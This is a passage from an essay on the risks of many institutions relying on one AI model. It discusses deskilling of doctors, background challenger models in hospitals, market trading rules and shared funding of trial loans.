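Each officer becomes much more accurate, but the group becomes less accurate. Asking people to judge first therefore preserves their independence only if someone records and uses their first answers. A bank could let its officers revise their estimates for individual loans and have its risk department compare the average of their first estimates with the model's estimate.

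People also need practice to have a first answer worth recording. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to find growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result is consistent with doctors losing skill when they rely on AI.

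### The price of keeping alternatives

The most serious objection to enforced diversity is that it could make people use a worse model for the sake of others. A hospital that diagnosed some patients with a weaker system to give the profession a greater variety of opinions would be sacrificing those patients' interests. Even under the hiring theorem, sharing one model is preferable when it is much better than its rivals.

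Running the weaker system in the background avoids most of this harm. The hospital treats everyone according to the best available advice and records what the weaker system would have recommended. When the two disagree, a doctor reviews the case. This mainly takes computing and staff time, and a hospital can limit both by sampling cases.

In financial markets, rules about when trades happen may also be a cheaper protection than rules about models. In Kohli's simulation, spreading out trades and varying clients' risk rules reduced the worst market falls far more than using ten providers did, though neither would remove an error in the models' valuations.

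A challenger model running in the background can't show whether refused borrowers, such as the taxi drivers in the earlier example, would have repaid. To find out, some lender has to make trial loans. That lender will bear the losses if the popular models are right, but if they are wrong, its rivals can see the drivers' repayment records and start lending to them too. A regulator or an industry fund that shared the cost of trial loans would make them much easier to justify.
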